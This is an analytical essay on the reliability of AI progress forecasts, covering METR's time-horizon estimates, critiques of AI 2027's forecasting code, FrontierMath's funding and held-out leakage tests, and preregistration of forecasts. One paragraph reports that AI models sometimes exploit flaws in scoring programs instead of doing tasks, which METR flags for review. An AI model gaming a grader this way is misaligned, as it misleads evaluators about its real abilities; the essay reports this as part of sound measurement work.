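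The 80% horizon can also fall when a model gets better at very hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged this limitation but kept the simple curve because it is easy to understand and the test has too few tasks to support a curve with many more parameters.

Barry concluded that reasonable alternatives mostly lower the latest 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. The resulting estimates generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

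### Too few tasks, and too few people timing them

Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve, and several outside critics had the same worry. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in METR's published data that were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. In reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

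METR has so few tasks that it struggles to tell individual models apart. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose confidence intervals overlap substantially even though Claude was obviously more capable in use.

METR's move to version 1.1 showed how much its results depend on the choice of tasks. The team added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. Without one, a team could unknowingly choose tasks that favour the growth rate it prefers. METR published both sets of results, so readers can see the effect of the change, though not which other tasks METR might have chosen.

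The human times are another weak point. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they lack the background knowledge an employee would have for each task. METR accepts that they therefore probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day.

METR researcher David Rein said in The Transcript Desk's interview that the team had timed people on roughly two-thirds of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. The longest tasks have the least evidence. Of the 31 that METR puts at eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions. Barry found that about 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at eight hours could take two.

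*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI models directly with METR's testers and looks for the task length at which the testers start to do better. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with them at every length, which is why the number in the title is so large. But METR has acknowledged that the testers had weak incentives. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon on this measure drops to 35.9 minutes. The date at which AI matches people still moves only from early to late 2026, because the measure is rising so fast.

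METR also has to decide how to score attempts in which an AI model exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which sometimes happens. METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious attempts, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Each decision can turn a pass into a fail, and it has more effect on the longest tasks because there are few other results. An outsider who refits the curves takes these decisions as given.

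### A horizon that becomes infinite in 45 months

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 with research supplements and code, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One supplement forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the supplement's main forecasters. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who had also criticised the FRI survey, critically examined the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast.

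The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work, and Lifland set it at 10 years. They gave a roughly 40–45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

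The second doubling therefore takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. Adding up all the doublings gives a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. If the simulation starts in April 2025, that is January 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear anywhere in the sum. As a function of the time *t* in months, the horizon is

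*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

where *H*₀ is the starting value. When titotal used the formula to find the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The starting value still affects when the curve crosses a finite threshold, but surprisingly little. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months, at 167 working hours a month, is about ten doublings above 15 minutes, and those take 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, requires 36 more doublings but adds only 15 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those 36 doublings would add more than 13 years.

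A Reddit user ran this test on the full simulation, which also includes slower curves and draws many of its inputs at random. With a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, so the starting value did affect the overall forecast. But if AI can only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, no sensible model should give superhuman coders much chance of arriving within about a year.

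As titotal acknowledged, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation over a short period. The simulation also stops using the curve once it reaches the threshold. The more serious objection was that the authors had little evidence for this curve. To show why that mattered, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The two fit the data almost indistinguishably, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Moss later found the same problem using more data and better statistics.

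The code also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The supposedly exponential version of the forecast also included this speed-up, so its growth was faster than exponential.

In their preferred method, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. But the program never used the fitted date. Instead, it used a range that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised.

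A graph that the team had promoted as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model. The version on the website also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15 minutes and left out METR's two earliest models.

### The bounty and the later models

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication. Afterwards he and Kokotajlo paid the blogger $500 under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and that the write-up should explain both the hidden speed-up and the adjusted RE-Bench dates. They also thought it plausible that the model should not include RE-Bench at all.

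They completely withdrew one argument for acceleration, which was that METR's trend understates how fast growth is speeding up because it uses release dates and developers now release models sooner after training them. Shorter delays actually make progress look faster by release date than it was. For example, if two models came out 24 months apart, the older one seven months after its training ended and the newer one after only one month, their training ended 30 months apart.

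Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected the claim that the forecast had failed. They defended using judgement where data are lacking, because they saw no way to model everything that matters from measured trends alone. They called theirs the best timelines model available and challenged critics to build a better one. They also defended the idea of acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks may be a smaller step for an AI than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. In reply, titotal pointed out that on their curve the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when computing power and staff would barely change in that time.

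Kokotajlo and Lifland first wrote that the criticism would not significantly move their median date. Lifland later edited the comment to say it plausibly could. In the discussion that followed, he said he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but "probably implicitly did to some extent". The choice of inputs could move the median by several years. In the original supplement, it was 2027 or 2028 with Lifland's or Jurkovic's inputs and 2032 with inputs from the forecasting group FutureSearch.

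Lifland had put a revised model online in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. It treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and usually delayed the acceleration until the horizon was longer. It also modelled research staff and AI's effects on their work in more detail. The median dates for a superhuman coder moved to 2029 and 2030 under the two methods, with a 25–40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. In titotal's view, most of the objections still applied, and the added complexity made the model harder to check.

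The group has since replaced it with the AI Futures Model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers published a simplified version, which should be easier for outsiders to examine. Comparing the dates in the original scenario with events is a separate test that doesn't depend on the code.

### How far the findings move the date

On an exponential trend with a doubling time of 4.3 months, lowering every horizon by 20% delays a milestone by 4.3 × log₂(1/0.8), or about six weeks. Barry's adjustment for errors in task lengths lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, and lowering every horizon by that much delays a milestone by less than three months. In Moss's analysis, the exponential and quadratic curves give dates for a 125-year horizon that are 31 months apart.

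The errors that outsiders and METR could demonstrate therefore mattered much less than the forecasters' assumptions about future growth, which nobody could show to be wrong. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research could predict faster growth from the same figures. More measurements would help, but METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit.

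The direction of the errors gives some grounds for suspicion. METR's penalty and most of Barry's alternatives suggest that METR had overstated the 50% horizons of the newest models, an error that a funder worried about AI might welcome. But these findings are not independent evidence, because they largely result from the same shortage of long tasks. The same analysis also found that METR had probably understated the 80% horizons.

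The AI 2027 mistakes lean more clearly towards early dates. The withdrawn argument, the research speed-up and the misplaced point on the graph all made progress look faster. However, titotal was looking for overconfidence and would have been less likely to notice errors in the other direction. The authors also believed in short timelines before they built the model, and Lifland's admission about the inputs is enough to explain the lean. The code would not show whether a funder had chosen them because of those beliefs.

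## FrontierMath and the problem of data that must stay private

Outsiders could retrace Epoch AI's compute estimates and critique the AI 2027 forecast in detail because anyone can download the material behind them. The questions in an AI test are harder to share. Developers train language models on text from the internet, and a model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Publishing the questions helps reviewers check the test but can make later scores useless.

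FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, would be easy to spoil in this way. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, and a model gets one point for submitting a short program that returns it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 281718171540 as the answer to one published problem as it was first worded. A model could not realistically guess that number, but one that had memorised it would get the point without doing any mathematics.

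A developer can also exploit the questions without putting any answers into its training data. It could train a model on similar problems, or try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score. The score would then rise faster than the model's general mathematical ability. So the people who run a test have to limit who sees it, and outsiders have to trust claims that they could check if the data were open.

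### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who knew

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. According to a later post on the forum LessWrong, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

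Tamay Besiroglu, who had led the Chinchilla replication, replied for Epoch AI in January 2025. He wrote that the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing who was funding the benchmark and how much of the data OpenAI could see. Staff had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, and he called this inconsistency a mistake.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It confirms that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, but adds that the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

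Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from saying that it had a sponsor. Someone who read only Besiroglu's reply would probably blame the contract for the mathematicians not being told, while in the later account, most of the blame falls on Epoch AI. Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. For about six weeks, readers couldn't allow for the funder's interest because the funder had not yet agreed to disclose it.

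According to the fuller account, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them all. It has all the questions, and all the solutions except those to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. A hostile reviewer would therefore need the funder's consent to examine the benchmark.

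OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train models on the problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce but hardly easier to check, since outsiders can't inspect the company's training data. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. If true, that rules out subtler kinds of misuse too, but this claim also rests on OpenAI's word.

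The held-out set was meant to make such promises less important. Besiroglu described it in his reply as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

### What 50 held-out problems can show

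If a developer has trained a model on the solutions it holds, the model should do better on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions the developer has never seen. Similar scores on the two groups suggest that leaked solutions explain little of the result.

Some gap will appear by luck even without a leak. Suppose a model scores about 25% overall, as OpenAI reported for o3, on 250 problems with seen solutions and 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

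√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 13 points.

A developer could cheat a lot and still produce a gap of only 13 points between a model's scores on the seen and held-out problems. A model that can really solve 15% of the problems but has memorised the answers to a random 38 of the 250 seen ones would get about 28% on the seen problems and 15% on the held-out ones, for an overall score of 26%. The leak would have raised its overall score by more than two-thirds, and the test would detect it only about half the time.

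Adding more seen problems would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out ones. Dividing the 300 problems equally between seen and held-out would have lowered the threshold to about 10 points, but OpenAI would have had to give up the solutions to half the problems it had paid for.

The test can also miss a leak. OpenAI has the questions for the held-out problems in the original set, so it could use them to guide training or pay mathematicians to solve them. Both scores would then rise, and the gap between them would stay small.

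### Epoch AI's own tests of OpenAI's models

Epoch AI tested o3 itself after OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and o3 scored 10%, as *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* reported. To explain why OpenAI's figure was 25%, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing time, and noted that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch AI's test.

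o3's lower score in Epoch AI's test shows how much a developer can raise a score by choosing the test conditions, even if it never misuses the questions. The lower score is not good evidence of a leak. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so memorised answers should have helped o3 in Epoch AI's test too.

Epoch AI has since become much more open about the arrangement. It states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. It also discloses that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, and that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control. Testing a model means sending the questions to whoever runs it, so Epoch AI tested one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

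Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states how much of the benchmark OpenAI can access. Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate mathematics, had 290 unpublished problems. OpenAI has all 290 questions and 237 of the solutions, and the other 53 solutions are held out. Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems, had 48 unpublished problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of them and neither for the other 20.

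Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* report results for two earlier models. The table's last column gives the Fisher's exact test probability of a gap at least as unlikely as the one observed if the two groups were equally hard and nothing had leaked.

| Model | Tier | Solved, solution seen by OpenAI | Solved, held out | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
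| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | about 22% |

Only the Tiers 1–3 gap is in the direction a leak would produce, and at 10 points it is below the 15 needed for significance. Epoch AI concluded that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was significant and that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of over-fitting (a score inflated by exposure to the test).

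GPT-5.2 Pro's gap does pass the 5% standard, but in the opposite direction. The model did much better on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Leaked solutions can't explain that, so the likeliest explanation, apart from luck, is that the 20 held-out problems are easier. (The three Tier 4 rows don't confirm one another, because related models tend to solve the same problems.)

If the held-out problems are easier, the test could miss a leak. Suppose a model with no leaked solutions would score 40 points higher on the held-out problems than on the seen ones. If a leak added 20 points to its score on the seen problems, its held-out score would still be 20 points higher. Epoch AI could correct for this by splitting a Google model's results in the same way, since Google has none of the solutions. If the held-out score exceeded the seen score by much more for Google's model than for OpenAI's, a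 leak might be the reason.

More recent scores leave less room for doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the new model. By then, Epoch AI had corrected the tier and reduced it to 41 unpublished problems. If the score covers all 41, the model missed only one, so it missed at most one of the held-out problems.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

A held-out set can't show whether the official answers are right. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had serious errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, staff found a badly worded question and a faulty grading program in Tier 4. Five versions of OpenAI's models gained points when Epoch AI corrected the grading.

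The extent of the errors became clear only when Epoch AI used AI models to help review the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI staff thought most of the flags were valid and began a human review.

A month later, on 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, staff corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, they corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. This share was higher than May's, so the human reviewers probably either found more errors or counted less serious ones.

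The errors had already affected a claim about the limits of AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by an AI model. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with many more attempts. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for models at the time.

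The review later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%. The remaining 57% matches the share that the models of October 2025 had already solved. If most of the errors caused the grader to reject correct answers, those models had solved nearly every problem they could get credit for. The match may be partly a coincidence, because some errors were probably milder and models may have given the expected answer to some faulty problems. Even so, the estimate that 20% of the problems were out of reach no longer has much support. Epoch AI had also projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026, and whether such a forecast comes true depends on the answer key as well as on progress in AI.

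Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, on a site that collects posts about AI, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings of models broadly similar. The errors had therefore made OpenAI's models look weaker than they were. The company would hardly have wanted that, so funder bias is unlikely to explain them.

The few problems that Epoch AI published give some evidence on whether publishing the rest would have exposed the errors sooner. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reported that the first public example was "just non-sense as stated", and its author confirmed that it contained a meaningless formula. Apparently nobody had told Epoch AI about the error before. Another problem, in a public set dated February 2025, kept its faulty wording until January 2026, although several models had been giving the correct answer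 to the question as written.

Publication helped, but slowly. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and few specialists will spend that long on somebody else's test without being paid. Rival developers would have had a better reason to look, because each error they found might raise their own scores. But OpenAI had the same incentive and most of the solutions, and the errors still lasted until 2026. Full publication would probably have exposed some of them sooner, but the benchmark would have lost its value as a test of unseen problems. The large review also depended on AI models that could follow the mathematics, which were not available when FrontierMath came out.

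Epoch AI could have tested the original error estimate without publishing anything. Mathematicians had vetted every problem and errors remained, so checking somebody else's solution evidently wasn't enough. With OpenAI's permission, Epoch AI could have paid outsiders to solve 30 randomly chosen problems without seeing the official answers. They would have found about two faulty problems if the error rate was 7%, and about 13 if it was 42%. Even if they had missed half the errors, they would have shown that the original estimate was far too low.

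### METR's public and private tasks

METR also keeps most of its test private, and its results show how hard it can be to tell a leak from a real improvement. Of its 228 tasks, 34 are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, which the AI 2027 forecasters also used.

Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10%, but METR found that it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

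A leak could produce this pattern. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on optimisation tasks in general, and RE-Bench consists of such tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

METR's explanation is plausible, but comparing public with private tasks can't confirm it, because every RE-Bench task is public. METR therefore can't tell from the scores whether a model is good at optimisation or has seen the tasks. It could find out by writing new optimisation tasks of similar length and keeping them private. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, a leak would be very unlikely.

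### Tests with nothing to leak

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using questions that are newer than the model's training data. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected its benchmark results, so it also tested GPT-6 Astra on vulnerabilities from the previous three months. But such a test soon goes out of date, and OpenAI built this one and graded its own model on it.

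Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also describes a collection of open problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can verify. Because there are no known answers to leak, there is much less reason to keep the questions secret. But such a hard test is a poor measure of gradual progress. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend when every score is zero.

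Another set has 68 open problems. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that 50 of the problems came from a Google collection and that AI translated the other 18 into Lean. Epoch AI warns that the translations may contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid for the statement as written, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

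## How forecasts are recorded before the outcome is known

Preregistration works even when forecasters can't share their data or code, because a test with secret questions still produces a score that anyone can compare with a forecast made beforehand.

### From question to published result

The forecaster first writes a question that different people would answer the same way once the outcome is known. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", so an arbiter had to settle the bet. Forecasts by AI companies can be just as vague. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI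 by early 2027?* had to supply a precise definition before it could give the prediction a probability of about 6%.

Next, the forecaster records the dated forecast somewhere they can't alter it. The forecast must be final before the outcome becomes known. Metaculus lets people update their forecasts until a question closes, which is a problem when nobody knows in advance when the event will happen. An early Metaculus draft policy proposed closing some questions retroactively so that late forecasts would not count.

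Finally, a resolver rules on what happened, and the forecaster publishes every result, including the misses. A forecaster who writes on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence followed the whole process for 2025. On 13 December 2024, the forecaster registered answers to 11 questions in a survey by Sage, which ruled on the outcomes a year later. The forecaster then reported that their forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

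Researchers also preregister analysis plans, which state how they will turn data into a result. Unlike a forecast, a plan cannot be scored against events. It only lets readers check whether the researchers later did something else. In the invented case of the institute forecasting a 10²⁹ FLOP training run, the preregistered forecast would be "October 2028". The plan would state which models the institute will include, how it will estimate the growth rate, and that it will also publish the version with power shortages. Readers who saw only the forecast would not know that this second version existed.

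### Platforms, registries and sealed forecasts

Forecasters can lodge a forecast in three main ways.

| Method | What outsiders see before the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public platform, such as Metaculus | The question and the forecast | The platform usually controls the wording and the ruling |
| Research registry | A dated plan or forecast, sometimes only after a delay | Nobody may check whether the published study followed it |
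| Sealed commitment | A string of characters that hides the text | The forecaster chooses whether to reveal the text |

Academic researchers mostly use registries. For example, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on whether people can tell a chatbot from a human.

A forecaster who can't publish yet, such as an engineer who has seen her employer's purchase orders for chips, can seal her forecast. She runs the text through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one. She publishes the string now and the text later. Anyone can then rerun the function to confirm that the text is the one she sealed.

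The forecaster also has to add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Without it, if the forecast were only a whole-number percentage, a rival could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

A hash proves when somebody wrote a forecast, but not whether they wrote others. Five yes/no questions have 2⁵, or 32, possible sets of answers. A forecaster can hash all 32, wait for the outcomes, and reveal only the set that got every question right. Its date is genuine, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 31 will be impressed, because someone guessing at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. With ten questions the forecaster would need 1,024 hashes, which a laptop can produce in well under a second.

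A complete public list prevents this trick. The forecaster numbers every sealed forecast, posts them all and promises to open each by a set date. Readers count any that stay sealed as wrong. Someone who sealed all 32 sets would have to show them all. On each question, half of the sets are right and half are wrong, so if every answer is stated with certainty, the average Brier score is 0.5. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a better score of 0.25.

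But a list covers only the forecasts made under one name. A foundation could get much the same effect, even if no forecasts were sealed, by paying several institutes for forecasts and later publicising the one that came true.

### Forecasts of a trial that surprised almost everyone

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of AI coding tools with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it before the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on that task.

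The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. The team also described the study to 34 economics experts, who predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Without the forecasts, the result would have been easy to dismiss as obvious, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers knew them far better than any AI model could. The experts had these details and still got the direction wrong. The developers were also wrong about AI, but they weren't bad at forecasting in general. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long.

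The payment the experts were offered had a flaw, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Experts guessed how many times as long the tasks would take without AI as with it, and most were offered

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

The floor at zero stops anyone from owing money, but it also makes the rule improper, meaning that an expert can expect to earn more by guessing something other than her true average. Take an expert who sees an 80% chance that the answer is 1 (no effect) and a 20% chance that it is 3, which average to 1.4. Without the floor, she would expect $18 for guessing 1.4 and $10 for guessing 1. With it, she would expect $33.60 and $40, so she would do better to ignore the chance of a large speed-up. This flaw probably lowered the guesses, if it affected them at all, so it is unlikely to explain why they were too high.

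The trial also shows why an analysis plan matters. The plain ratio of average times in the two groups gives a slowdown of 34%. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. The correction is sensible, but a team that wanted a more dramatic result could have led with 34%. Registering the method beforehand would remove that choice and tell anyone forecasting the result which number they were trying to predict.

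### When the measurement goes bad

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than it measured.

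Suppose a forecaster had recorded a prediction in mid-2025 that METR's next trial would find a 30% time saving. The forecast would have been wrong on the question as written, even though developers might really have been saving that much time. Careful wording and a reliable date don't prevent this problem if the measurement named in the question is no longer accurate.

Surveys are an alternative to trials. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Researchers can check that forecast by repeating the question then. But the developers in the first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so we may not learn much about AI even if a forecast of what people will say about it comes true. METR's staff, who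 know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

### When would an AI count as "weakly general"?

Some of the most quoted dates in AI forecasting come from a question that Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, posted on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four things that a single AI system must do:

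- reliably pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a set of questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
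- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Turing test is the hardest to rule on, because the prize no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the rules from archived pages. Four judges each questioned four pairs of one bot and one human, for 25 minutes a pair, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers last used judges in 2018, so the judged contest had already ended when the question opened.

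In experiments by Jones and Bergen, people talked for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. A resolver who accepts a five-minute test could say that an AI had met this criterion by March 2025, while one who requires 25 minutes with expert judges could say that nobody has shown that one has.

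The SAT criterion may be even harder for a modern model to meet. The model's training data very likely include more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can rarely check. Read literally, the limit on SAT exams in the training data could rule out a system that could easily do well on the exam.

Who decides how a question resolves also matters. Under the early text, a credible statement by the developer that its system met the criteria was enough to resolve the question, although the developer might gain a great deal from the announcement. If anyone objected, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote. Under Metaculus's guidelines for question writers, however, only its administrators resolve questions, and authors should not reserve that power for themselves. The guidelines also discourage questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve,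 and this one would surely take longer.

A resolver can also decline to choose an outcome. Metaculus resolved a related question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". That is fair to the forecasters, but if resolvers void the questions on which people disagreed most, the remaining track record will consist of the easier ones.

Other platforms give the person who wrote the question more say in how it is resolved. On Manifold, a site where users set up their own prediction markets, moderators don't overturn a creator's ruling if it can be defended, "even if poorly". A creator who stands to gain from an ambiguous ruling normally gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time.

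### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI 2027 team had no outside resolver for the scenario's predictions about 2025, so two of its authors graded them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They also published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and ruling.

Some of the scenario's predictions were easy to judge. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted.

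The overall figure depends on how the graders averaged 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate. The table shows when the "takeoff" from automated coding to superintelligence would start under each average. The scenario put that start at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives the new number of months from publication to takeoff.

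| Method of averaging | Pace | Start of takeoff at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| The authors' headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |

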